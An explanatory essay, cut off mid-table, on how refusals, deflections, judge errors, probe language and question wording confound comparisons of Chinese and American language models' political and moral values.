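# Confounds in cross-national comparisons of language model values

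## How models from different countries are compared, and how a comparison goes wrong

A large language model is a program that a company trains on a very large amount of text and then adjusts so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Until recently, American companies built almost all of the strongest models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu now compete with them, and people in many countries ask models from both countries about politics, history and morals. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether a model's answers reflect the country it comes from. They give models from each country the same questions and compare the answers.

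*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) found that Chinese models refuse political questions far more often than foreign ones. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese and American models both answer value surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. These findings could both be right, even though they look contradictory, because declining to discuss a protest and rating divorce on a ten-point scale are different behaviours. A confound could also partly explain either result. Here, a confound is any difference between the two groups of models other than country of origin, or any difference in how researchers question them, that affects the score.

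### The steps of a comparison

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones, and Haslett and colleagues compared ten from each country. Researchers usually choose models for their popularity, performance and availability, so the models from the two countries may also differ in size and age.

The researcher then needs access to the models. Some developers release open weights, the model parameters that anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. Otherwise, the researcher uses a hosted model through an app or a programming interface (API), along with anything the provider has added. This can include a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message) and a hosted filter (separate software that blocks or replaces questions or answers). Pan and Xu used APIs, and they warn that this may not capture what people see in the consumer apps.

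Studies also differ in probe language, the language in which the researcher asks the question. Many use English alone, or English and Chinese. Some add a persona by instructing the model to answer as, for example, a Chinese or American citizen.

Studies of refusal tend to ask open questions about people and events, while studies of values mostly borrow questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people. The two that matter most here are the World Values Survey and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0. Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan founded the World Values Survey in 1981 to、measure the social, political and religious values of representative samples of people. Its seventh wave holds answers from 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from the data archive GESIS. In one block of 19 questions, respondents rate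 how justifiable acts such as divorce or euthanasia are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The psychologists Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 with data from 25 populations, as *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023) describes. Respondents rate how well each of its 36 statements describes them, from 1 to 5, and receive scores for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

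Researchers rarely give a model a questionnaire unchanged. Most turn it into a forced choice, in which the model may reply only with a number or one of the listed options. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, lists 25 studies that put surveys to models, and 22 of them required this kind of answer. In his own experiments, he left out questions about income, health and personal experience, and changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life", because models would probably have rejected the originals. These changes are sensible, but they mean that the model and the human respondents have answered slightly different questionnaires.

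Researchers must then turn the outputs into numbers. This is easy when the model gives a rating from 1 to 10, but it may instead explain why it holds no opinions. Any output that does not answer the question is a non-answer. It may be a blocked request, a refusal (the model openly declines) or a deflection (the model neither declines nor answers, for example by changing the subject or pointing to official channels). Researchers can drop non-answers, assign them a neutral value or count them as a separate result, and each choice gives a different average. Researchers score longer answers using keyword searches, human readers or a model judge, which is another language model.

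Models also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so careful researchers repeat each question and average the answers. Haslett and colleagues asked each question 20 times in each condition. Ten of the 25 studies in Libovický's table relied on one answer per question, either a random draw or the model's most probable output. Repetition reduces random error but not errors that recur on every run, so repeating a misleading question can produce a precise but wrong average.

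Finally, the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's. This difference between models from one country and models from another is called the origin gap, and researchers usually attribute it to the country. But a country's companies share several things that might each affect the score: a legal regime, a home market, a stock of text in the national language, and a supply of engineers and chips. Pan and Xu state that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation causes the refusals they count.

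### The rules that lead researchers to expect a gap

Regulation is the usual reason for expecting models from different countries to differ. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. According to Pan and Xu, Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before release. Article 21 penalises violations under existing cybersecurity and data laws.

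A later national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), gives figures for this. It has been in effect since November 2025 and supports the filing and testing of such services. Its reference test uses at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer, drawn from separate banks. To comply, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. Both banks must cover every language the service supports.

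A developer who tunes a model to pass that test has more reason to build in refusals than a company outside the Chinese market. But the model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it is supposed to answer, and these include questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail, so the developer has to make it give acceptable answers instead. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that official rules have not affected a model.

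### Three different claims

How often a model refuses to answer can vary independently of what it says when it does answer, and the statement that Chinese and American models "have different values" can mean at least three things. The models may differ in what they will discuss, which researchers measure by how often they answer at all. They may differ in what they assert as fact, which researchers measure by accuracy or by the rate of state-aligned answers, which address the question but adopt the framing of the government of the developer's country. Or they may favour different things where no correct answer exists, as when a questionnaire asks whether loyalty matters more than equality.

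Evidence for one of these claims is poor evidence for another. A refusal to discuss a protest does not show approval or disapproval of the protesters. Pan and Xu acknowledge that a completely inaccurate answer may result from sparse training data or from filtering. A model might rate divorce exactly as an American model does and still decline to answer any question about Tibet.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tests nine models that take images as well as text, some Chinese and some not, and scores explicit refusal separately from what it calls state-aligned framing. Prompts in Chinese raised the framing rate in every model, by between 3.2 and 26.3 percentage points, and two different model judges agreed on the direction each time. But several models refused more often in English, and the overall refusal rate was slightly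 lower in Chinese. Counting only refusals would therefore have suggested that the language of the prompt hardly mattered.

### The observed score and its errors

It helps to write down what a score contains. For any one model,

*S = D + N + W + L + H + V*

where *S* is the score that the researcher observes and *D* is the model's disposition, the average answer it would give over all reasonable phrasings of the question in the setting that the claim is about. The other terms are errors. *N* comes from non-answers that end up in the average, *W* from the particular wording and format, *L* from the probe language, *H* from deployment (the system prompt and any hosted filter) and *V* from the version of the model that the researcher happened to reach.

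What counts as an error depends on the claim. If a researcher wants to know what a student in Shanghai sees in a chatbot app, the hosted filter is part of what they are studying, and *H* belongs in *D*. If the claim is about what the company trained into the model, the filter is a confound.

Now average over the models of each country and subtract, with Δ standing for the Chinese average minus the American one:

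*ΔS = ΔD + ΔN + ΔW + ΔL + ΔH + ΔV*

The left side is the published origin gap, and *ΔD* is what the researcher wanted to measure. An error that is equally large in both groups cancels out, but if an error is larger for one country's models than for the other's (a differential error), the difference is added to the published gap.

As an invented example, suppose that a survey item runs from 1 to 10, and that the Chinese models have an average disposition of 4.6 and the American models 4.9. Suppose also that a phrase in the question adds 0.5 points to the score of any model sensitive to it.

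| Effect of the wording | Chinese models | American models | Origin gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.3 |
| Adds 0.5 to every model | 5.1 | 5.4 | −0.3 |
| Adds 0.5 to Chinese models only | 5.1 | 4.9 | +0.2 |
| Adds 0.5 to American models only | 4.6 | 5.4 | −0.8 |

When the phrase affects every model equally, the gap is still correct even though all the scores are wrong. When it affects only the Chinese models, the gap changes sign, and when it affects only the American ones, the gap more than doubles. If it had shifted only the Chinese models' scores, and by 0.3, the gap would have vanished, and the researcher might have reported that the two countries' models hold the same values. Differential error can therefore distort findings of no difference as much as findings of difference.

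A wording effect that shifts every model's score equally cancels out when models are compared with each other, but not when they are compared with people, as they are in many survey studies. If Chinese respondents in the example average 4.0 on this item and Americans 6.0, both groups of models are closer to the Chinese respondents without the wording effect. With 0.5 added to every model's score, both are closer to the Americans, even though the gap between the two groups of models is unchanged.

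Real errors also don't simply add up. A model that already scores 9.8 on a ten-point scale cannot gain 0.5, so an influence common to all models can shift their scores by different amounts near the end of the scale. Errors can also interact, as when one phrasing provokes refusals that another avoids. Statistical methods can remove some errors. Haslett and colleagues rescale each model's ratings to an average of zero, which removes a general tendency to rate high but not an error that affects only some items.

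Survey researchers face the same problem with human respondents. Atari and colleagues report that researchers could not directly compare Iranians' and Americans' raw scores on the older version of the moral foundations questionnaire, because the two populations responded to the items in different patterns. Psychologists call this a lack of measurement invariance, and they test for invariance before they compare averages. Passing this test with people does not show that a questionnaire would also pass it with language models.

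### A common test for published comparisons

Six questions cover the ways in which a differential error can enter.

- How did the researchers treat non-answers? A reader needs the rate for each country's models, and needs to know whether the averages include them.
- How many wordings did they use? Wording variants are rephrasings, reorderings or reformattings that leave the meaning alone. With only one version of each question, nobody can separate *W* from *D*.
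- Which languages did they use, and did both groups of models get all of them? Chinese models asked in Chinese against American models asked in English is a comparison of two things at once.
- By which access route did they reach each model?
- Which versions did they test, and when? Behaviour can change between releases, or over time under one unchanged name, and this version drift may be as large as the gap in question.
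- How many models, from how many companies, stand for each country? Three releases from one developer are closer to one observation than to three.

A study doesn't need to eliminate an error if it can bound the error's size. Suppose that rewording can move a group's average by up to 0.5 points in either direction. The two groups might move in opposite directions, so wording alone could create a gap of 1.0. It couldn't explain all of a published gap of 1.4, but it could explain a gap of 0.3 unless the researchers show that the wording shifts both groups alike. If a study observes no gap, the true gap could still be anywhere from −1.0 to +1.0.

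The answers lead to one of four verdicts on each claim. Claims are judged separately because one paper may make a sound claim about refusals and a shaky one about values. A claim stands if the errors, once controlled or bounded, are too small to account for the result. It stands in a narrower form if the evidence supports only part of it. For example, a claim about Chinese models in general may be supported only for hosted models asked in Chinese in 2025. A claim falls if the reported design let in an error large enough to produce the whole result, or if the result disappears in a better-controlled comparison. The difference may still exist, but the study does not show it. A claim cannot be judged if the paper omits information needed to check it, such as the number of refusals behind its average ratings, though the claim may still be correct.

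## Refusals and evasions counted as answers

Non-answers cause the error *N* in the formula for the observed score. They can create or hide an origin gap if one country's models leave more questions unanswered than the other's, or leave different questions unanswered.

### Kinds of non-answer

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, analysed 156,486 responses from 14 American, Chinese, Russian, French and Israeli models. Each prompt asked a model, in one of six languages, to "tell me about" one of 2,371 political figures. About 3.3% of the responses were non-answers, which took several forms:

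- A block by a hosted filter, which reaches the researcher's program as an error code instead of text. Only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned such errors, and Gemini returned far more of them with its default safety filters on.
- A stock statement, which the provider has apparently written in advance. Noels and colleagues recognised these by finding identical text in reply to different prompts. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT gave them, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan occasionally did.
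- A refusal that the model composes itself. Every model produced some.
- A plea of ignorance, in which the model states that it has no information about the person.
- A deflection. In a reply about Hunter Biden, written in Russian, YandexGPT stated only that many websites cover the topic and added a link to a search engine.

Pleas of ignorance are hard to interpret because the output alone does not reveal their cause. The model may lack the information, in which case the gap reflects its training data and not a policy. But language models often invent an answer when they lack one, and Noels and colleagues suggest that declining to guess about certain politicians may still reflect a kind of caution.

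Deflections are easy to miss, and how common they are depends on the language. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found them in 23% of Chinese-language political answers and 2% of English ones.

The reason a model gives for refusing also matters. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the refusals by whether the model gave no reason, claimed to be incapable, cited its own rules or called the request wrong. Claims of incapacity include statements that an AI has no feelings or experiences. A model that replies this way to a survey question about divorce may be reacting to the request for an opinion, and might give the same reply to a question about gardening.

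Some outputs are hard to classify as answers or non-answers. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, put 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index to 26 models. Some replies stated that the model had no data but then estimated a "3". Others declined to offer a personal opinion but then gave the requested value as an illustration. Researchers have to decide whether to count these as answers, and the decision changes both the refusal rate and the average. Li and colleagues classify a response by the content it provides, even if it includes a stated refusal, because models sometimes say they refuse and then comply.

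### What common scoring methods do with them

Many researchers drop the questions that some models did not answer. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put 53 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and compared the answers with those of about 50,000 people. To compare every model on the same questions, they kept only those that all ten had answered, which removed eight. Most of the eight concerned controversial topics or specific institutions, and four were also among the questions that human respondents skip most often.

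In this study, most refusals came from the American models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 20.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 4.6%, while the two DeepSeek models refused 1.2% and 1.7%. Counting non-answers as answers can therefore cause large errors for American models as well as Chinese ones, and the direction of the error depends on what the researcher asks.

Wightman and colleagues report each model's agreement with the European respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the eight questions. Leaving them out lowered the DeepSeek scores by about 0.02 and the two GPT scores by 0.02 to 0.03, but changed the three Claude scores by no more than 0.004. It also widened the five American models' average lead over the two DeepSeek models by more than a third, from 0.039 to 0.054.

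Some studies exclude the whole model. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, used models' predictions of how favourably American voters would rate the 2024 presidential candidates, and kept a model only if a program could turn its output into percentages. This excluded GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro for both candidates and Claude 3 Haiku for Kamala Harris but not Donald Trump, so the results for the two candidates come from different sets of models. Parikh and colleagues list the excluded models and warn that the remaining ones may be unusually prone to confident forecasts. Haslett and colleagues likewise left five models out of one analysis because each had refused some items on every run.

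Coding a non-answer as neutral keeps all the models and questions in the comparison, but it invents data. Suppose two models would both rate an act 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 10. One always answers, while the other refuses 40% of the time, and the researcher enters each refusal as the midpoint, 5.5. The second model's average becomes 4.0, which makes its view appear more moderate even though the one-point gap comes entirely from the coding.

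Researchers can also search the text of a refusal for a number. This recovers the hedged "3", but it can turn a real non-answer into a rating. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes two such mistakes among 100 hand-checked outputs. The model had abstained, but the detector recorded a prominent number or option letter in its text as the answer.

Noels and colleagues had a related problem with invented answers. They discarded 8.8% of responses, more than twice the share of refusals, because the description did not match the person's Wikipedia entry. They reasoned that a provider is unlikely to train a model to make things up. Like a refusal, an invented biography leaves the reader uninformed, but it does not add to the refusal rate.

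Human survey data also have missing answers. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) removed every "No answer", "Don't know" and "Refused" from the Chinese and American World Values Survey data before comparing them with models. Survey statisticians call a skipped question "item non-response", and ignoring it or treating it wrongly can bias an estimate, as *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

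### Why the missing answers are not a random sample

Dropping non-answers can bias the averages, because models skip some subjects more than others. If models skipped questions at random, the averages would only be noisier. Zahraei and colleagues singled out 29 questions on subjects such as the acceptance of gay people, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance. Models with full conversational training refused these 23.9% of the time, compared with 12.4% for harmless questions such as how important family is.

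These are also subjects on which societies disagree. Developers have the most reason to train a model to be cautious on subjects that divide the public at home or that regulators monitor, and one would expect models from different countries to differ on those same subjects. The questions that every model answers are more likely to be uncontroversial. Dropping the rest therefore tends to make the models look more alike than they are, although the European example shows that it can also widen a gap.

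Models from different countries also refuse different questions. According to Noels and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often when the prompt named a Chinese-born figure, though Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures. The two Russian models refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and Gemini, with its default filters, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. A researcher who kept only the figures that every model described would therefore lose some of the most informative cases from all three countries.

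Whether a model answers can depend as much on the prompt as on the subject. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models survey questions with various instructions about how to reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku often failed to answer when the prompt gave them no motivation, while Claude 3 Haiku failed only when the prompt pushed it towards a particular conclusion. A comparison of two prompts may therefore also compare different sets of models, because the models that answer one prompt may not answer the other.

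Researchers can only infer that the missing answers would have been different, because they cannot see an answer that a model withholds. Zahraei and colleagues came closest to checking. For models that refused in words, they measured the probability that the model gave to each answer option at the point where the refusal began, and compared the results with survey data from the country in question. On the 29 sensitive questions, these estimates of the withheld answers matched the human averages slightly better than the answers that models gave freely, at 0.718 against 0.690 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference disappeared on a wider set of 222 questions, and the estimates for single questions shift when the researcher relabels the options. Even so, the result counts against treating the visible answers as a fair sample of all answers.

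### How far the missing answers could move a score

A researcher who doesn't know what the missing answers would have been can still work out how much they could matter. Take a score between 0 and 1, and suppose that a model answers a share *p* of the items with a mean of *m*. At one extreme, all the missing answers would have been 0, and at the other, all would have been 1. The mean over all items must therefore lie between

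*pm* and *pm* + (1 − *p*)

The distance between the two limits is 1 − *p*, the non-answer rate. This worst-case bound requires no assumption about why the model did not answer. For a scale from 1 to 10, the researcher first subtracts 1 from each rating and divides the result by 9.

In a hypothetical example, model A answers 40% of the items, with a mean of 0.7, and model B answers 98%, with a mean of 0.5.

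| Model | Share answered | Mean of the answers | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 98% | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The gap between A's mean and B's could be anywhere from −0.23 (A's lowest possible mean minus B's highest, 0.28 − 0.51) to +0.39 (A's highest minus B's lowest, 0.88 − 0.49), so either could have the higher mean. A study that drops non-answers would report that A scores 0.2 higher than B.

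By the same arithmetic, if B's overall mean is about 0.5, the published result reverses when A's withheld answers average less than about 0.37. A reader can judge whether so low an average is plausible for those items. For A to score above B whatever its withheld answers were, it would have had to answer at least 73% of the items with the same mean.

Worst-case bounds are sometimes informative. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 gave at least one answer to 90.6% of the questions and scored 0.746 for agreement with Europeans. DeepSeek V4 answered all the questions and scored 0.632. Even if Claude had received the lowest possible score on every question it didn't answer, its lead would have shrunk only from 0.11 to roughly 0.04. The result is less secure if every refused run counts as missing, including refusals of questions that the model answered on other runs. The lead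 then lies between about −0.05 and +0.17. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to count missing answers by question or by run, and should report their choice.

### A low refusal rate is not openness

Some studies make the opposite mistake and treat the share of questions a model answers as a measure of how freely it speaks. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead. Frank tested nine small open-weight models, eight from Chinese developers and one, Phi-4-mini, from Microsoft. His main behavioural prompts are 32 questions on eight subjects that are sensitive in China, in four tones from neutral to provocative. He paired each with a question of the same structure about a subject elsewhere, matching the Tiananmen Square killings with the Kent State University shootings, for example, and Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans. The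 pairing helps to separate a reaction to Chinese politics from a reaction to harsh questions in general.

A smaller set contains 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese. Two people independently coded 128 answers that four of the models gave to these questions, and could assign an answer to more than one category.

| Model (developer) | Refused | State-aligned | Evasive | Accurate | Factual errors |
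|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 0% | 94% | 12% | 3% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 12% | 0% | 3% | 88% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 0% | 9% | 59% | 34% | 19% |

GLM-4-9B looks like the most restrictive of the four models if only refusals are counted, but it is also by far the most accurate. Qwen2.5-7B never refused, and almost everything it wrote followed the Chinese government's framing. The only American model was evasive more often than any of the Chinese ones, so ranking the four by evasions would give yet another order. Frank reports that newer Qwen models also combine few refusals with heavily slanted answers.

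The coders agreed more on some categories than on others. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 1 when two coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa was 1.0 for refusals, 0.79 for state-aligned answers, 0.68 for accuracy, 0.54 for factual errors and 0.40 for evasion. The coding behind the contrast between Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B is therefore fairly reliable, but the coding behind the 59% for Phi-4-mini is not. Each model gave 32 answers to 16 prompts, so some prompts must have been repeated, and gentler questions might have produced different results.

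### How well researchers recognise a non-answer

Refusal rates depend on how researchers detect refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) names three automatic methods: keyword search, classifiers trained on examples of refusals, and model judges. People can also read the answers, but this is slow, and most studies do it only for a sample.

Keyword search, which Pan and Xu also used, takes the least effort. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes phrases as ordinary as "I don't" and "I am sorry", and human readers then checked the responses. In an example of a false alarm from *sudoLLM* (2025), a reply to a medical question begins "I am sorry to hear about" the patient's discomfort and then gives advice. Keyword search also misses deflections that contain none of the listed phrases, and each probe language needs its own list.

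*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared keyword search and a trained classifier with three human annotators. The prompts mixed unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. The classifier did better than keyword search, but both figures in the table below leave out the responses the annotators disagreed on, which are probably the difficult ones.

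| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*) | Safety prompts | 90.0% agreement with people |
| Trained classifier (same work) | Same responses | 96.3% agreement |
| Rules for extracting ratings (Wightman and colleagues) | 127 survey replies that were not a single number | 97.6% correct |
| Model judge (Li and colleagues) | 100 replies to harmful requests | 95% agreement on whether the model complied |
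| Model judge (*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*) | 100 answers | 84% agreement; 43 abstentions against 33 by people |
| Model judge (Zahraei and colleagues) | 500 survey replies that the judge had marked as refusals | 27.2% contained an answer |
| Two model judges (Frank) | 96 answers on Chinese politics | Evasion in 45% and 32%, against 16% by a person |

Model judges do well on plain refusals and worse on anything vaguer, though these tests each used different material and are not directly comparable. The judge that Li and colleagues used agreed with people on only 83% of refusals when deciding whether the model had supplied a substitute for what the user wanted. Deflections often look much like such substitutes. The judge in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* mostly went wrong when a model expressed doubt at length and then gave a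 definite answer. In an example from Noels and colleagues, Gemini was asked about Michael Collins and began by explaining that the name belongs to both an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, which the judge marked as a refusal.

In Frank's comparison, the model judges classed answers as evasive two to three times as often as the human reader did. Gemini 2.5 Flash classed 43 of the 96 answers as evasive, and the human agreed on 14. Of the other 29, the human rated about half as partly factual and a fifth as accurate. The judges had apparently treated incomplete answers as politically cautious. Most of the 96 answers came from models that Frank had altered for another experiment, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary models. Judges may still overcount evasion in other studies where they grade answers about China. Frank also found that some leading models refuse to classify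 answers on Chinese politics, so a judge can add its own refusals to the data.

Errors in detecting non-answers can distort comparisons between models even when the error rates are the same for every model. If a detector catches a share *s* of the real non-answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the real answers, a model whose true non-answer rate is *r* will appear to have a rate of *sr* + *f*(1 − *r*), and the true difference between two models will be multiplied by *s* − *f*. The detector in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* caught 91% of the real abstentions and wrongly flagged 19% of the real answers. With those figures, a true difference of 30 percentage points would appear to be about 22, and a model that never refused would appear to refuse 19% of the time.

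If *f*, the share of answers wrongly flagged as refusals, is larger for one country's models, the detector can create a gap in refusal rates even when the true rates are equal. Zahraei and colleagues found that this kind of error varied between models. They calculated how much more often each model refused sensitive questions than harmless ones, before and after reclassifying flagged replies that did contain an answer. The difference fell from 20.5 percentage points to 1.9 for the Arabic-specialised model FANAR-1.9B, and from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B. It changed little or rose slightly for the other 24 models. FANAR and Aya both tend to write long, hedged replies that wander off the subject, and the judge had misclassified such replies as refusals. A researcher who knows *f* and *s*, the share of refusals correctly detected, can calculate the true rate as (observed rate − *f*) / (*s*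 − *f*), but needs separate values for each model and language.

### What a study should report

The most useful thing a study can publish is the non-answer rate for every model on every item in each probe language, with separate columns for blocks, refusals, pleas of ignorance and deflections. One rate per country is too coarse, because a model that skips 5% of the questions on every subject can have the same overall rate as a model that skips every question on one subject, and only the second removes a subject from the comparison. If the study also compares models with people, readers need the rates at which people answered "don't know" or declined to answer.

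Readers also need to know how the researchers detected non-answers, and how often the method erred on each model. People should check samples of both the outputs that passed as answers and those that did not. Zahraei and colleagues, for example, had people check 500 replies, but the judge had marked all of them as refusals, so the check could reveal false alarms but not missed refusals.

Researchers should report the averages both for all the items each model answered and for only the items every model answered, with the worst-case bounds beside them. If the bounds include zero, researchers can try to narrow them by asking the declined questions again in another form. Zahraei and colleagues found that models refused 24.1% of the sensitive questions when told to answer as a citizen of a given country, but only 17.6% when asked how an average citizen would respond. The extra answers, however,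 are estimates of what other people think rather than the model's own ratings.

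## Sensitivity to the wording and format of survey questions

Wording and format cause the error *W* in the formula for the observed score, and they can distort a comparison even when every model answers every item. In the World Values Survey, an interviewer talks with the respondent and records a score, but a researcher who questions a model has to decide every detail in advance, including the opening phrase, the order and labels of the options, the direction of the scale and the form of the reply.

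### From survey item to recorded answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose a prompt contains a statement, four options labelled A to D and the cue "Answer:". The researcher can let the model write a reply, either by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) or by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampling). Alternatively, the researcher can read the probabilities of the four letters before the model writes anything and rescale them to add up to 1.

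Reading the probabilities of the answer letters takes little compute and always produces an answer, even where the model would have written something else. In an invented example, the model gives a probability of 0.96 to "As", the start of "As an AI, I have no opinions", and divides the other 0.04 among the letters: 0.020 for A, 0.010 for B, 0.006 for C and 0.004 for D. After rescaling the letter probabilities to sum to 1, the researcher records a 50% preference for A and no non-answer, although the model would probably have refused.

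A model may also favour a letter, a number or a position in the list regardless of the option attached to it, so the direction of the scale matters. When Libovický asked models how important family is, 1 meant "very important", but in the survey's questions about whether acts are justifiable, 1 means "never". A model that merely preferred low numbers would therefore appear to value family and oppose divorce. Phrasing a question positively or negatively can also change the answers. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) asked LaMDA, a Google model from 2022, about family in versions that used "important", "not important" and "unimportant", and got different answers.

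A model told to reply only with a number leaves out any reasoning it would otherwise have written first. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a rating given after a paragraph of argument can differ from one given immediately.

### The early demonstrations

Much of the early evidence concerns the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test places them on an economic axis from left (−10) to right (+10) and a social axis from libertarian (−10) to authoritarian (+10).

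In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of those studies had told the models to pick an option. The researchers then gave the test to ten models without that instruction. Four never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant, a model from the French company Mistral, gave one only 76% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63 argued both sides, but only six refused outright. Models also gave different answers when they could reply at length.

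How the researchers applied pressure also affected whether models complied. When the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job, Meta's Llama 2 models stopped complying, while one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 complied more often. GPT-4 rarely complied with any version of the prompt. The choice of instruction can therefore determine which models are included in a comparison.

Röttger and colleagues also tested ten versions of the opening question on the two models that complied most. These are the results that they describe in detail:

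| Model | Opening question | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Asks how the model "perceives" the statement | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Asks for its "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Asks how the model "perceives" the statement | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Asks it to "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Both models always scored as libertarian left, so the broad description did not change. But each model's score moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. With the word "perceive", Mistral gave the more left-wing of its two results and GPT-3.5 gave the less left-wing of its two. The economic gap between the French and the American model was then 4.5 points. Comparing Mistral's "perspective" score from one study with GPT-3.5's "state" score from another would give a gap of only 0.4 points.

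Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, studied labels and order by reading token probabilities. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models. To separate the content of an option from its label, they repeated each question with the options in different orders. They defined a model's "A-bias" as

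P(the model chooses "A") − 1/*k*

where *k* is the number of options. If a model responds only to content, it should choose "A" equally often as any other letter once the order is random, and the A-bias is zero. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and it was particularly strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Additional training to follow instructions made little difference to it.

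When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the different orders, the answers of the models without such training became almost uniform, as if chosen at random. This can make a model falsely resemble a country. If people in one country split 50–50 on a question and people in another split 90–10, a model that answers at random will look like the first country, even if it has learned nothing about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern among American subgroups, where models seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were spread most evenly. The problem may be smaller in large models, since instruction-trained models above 70 billion parameters came closer to the census data.

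### Three hundred versions of one test

These experiments used models that are now several generations old. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, September 2026) again used the Political Compass Test, with four Gemma 3 models from Google and four Qwen 3 models from Alibaba. The sample contains one American and one Chinese model family, although the study was not about national differences.

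Debevc and colleagues varied eight features of the prompt at once: the language (14 options), an introductory note about the test, the wording of the instruction, whether the question or the options came first, the type of label, the order of labels and options, and the length and wording of any persona. With a persona, these features allow 134,400 combinations. For each model and persona, the researchers sampled 300 combinations that covered every setting of every feature about evenly. They put all 62 statements to the model in each combination, and repeated this at three levels of numerical precision because people often compress open-weight models to run them on smaller computers. They calculated the expected position on each axis from token probabilities.

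Language had one of the largest effects, often moving a model's position by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction and the format of the answers also had clear effects, while numerical precision mattered least. Putting the options before the question had a consistently smaller effect than language. Telling the model at the start that it was taking a political test usually moved it slightly towards the centre.

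Shifts of this size are small compared with those produced by assigning a persona. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.7 on the economic axis by default, −7.4 as a Marxist and +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics. But two companies' default models may differ far less than these two personas do, and a shift of 0.8 could then be as large as the difference between the models.

The order of the answer options can distort scores more. Debevc and colleagues worked out the test's scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. According to their reconstruction, a model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis. It would look authoritarian even though its answers would not depend on what the statements say. Averaging over reversed orders and labels moves such a model to the centre of both axes, which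 makes it look like a moderate instead.

The researchers checked how often each model's most probable answer was in the left or libertarian direction, to distinguish a politically moderate model from one whose answers don't depend on the statements. A model that answers at random would score 50%.

| Model (parameters) | Economic statements answered in the left direction | Social statements answered in the libertarian direction |
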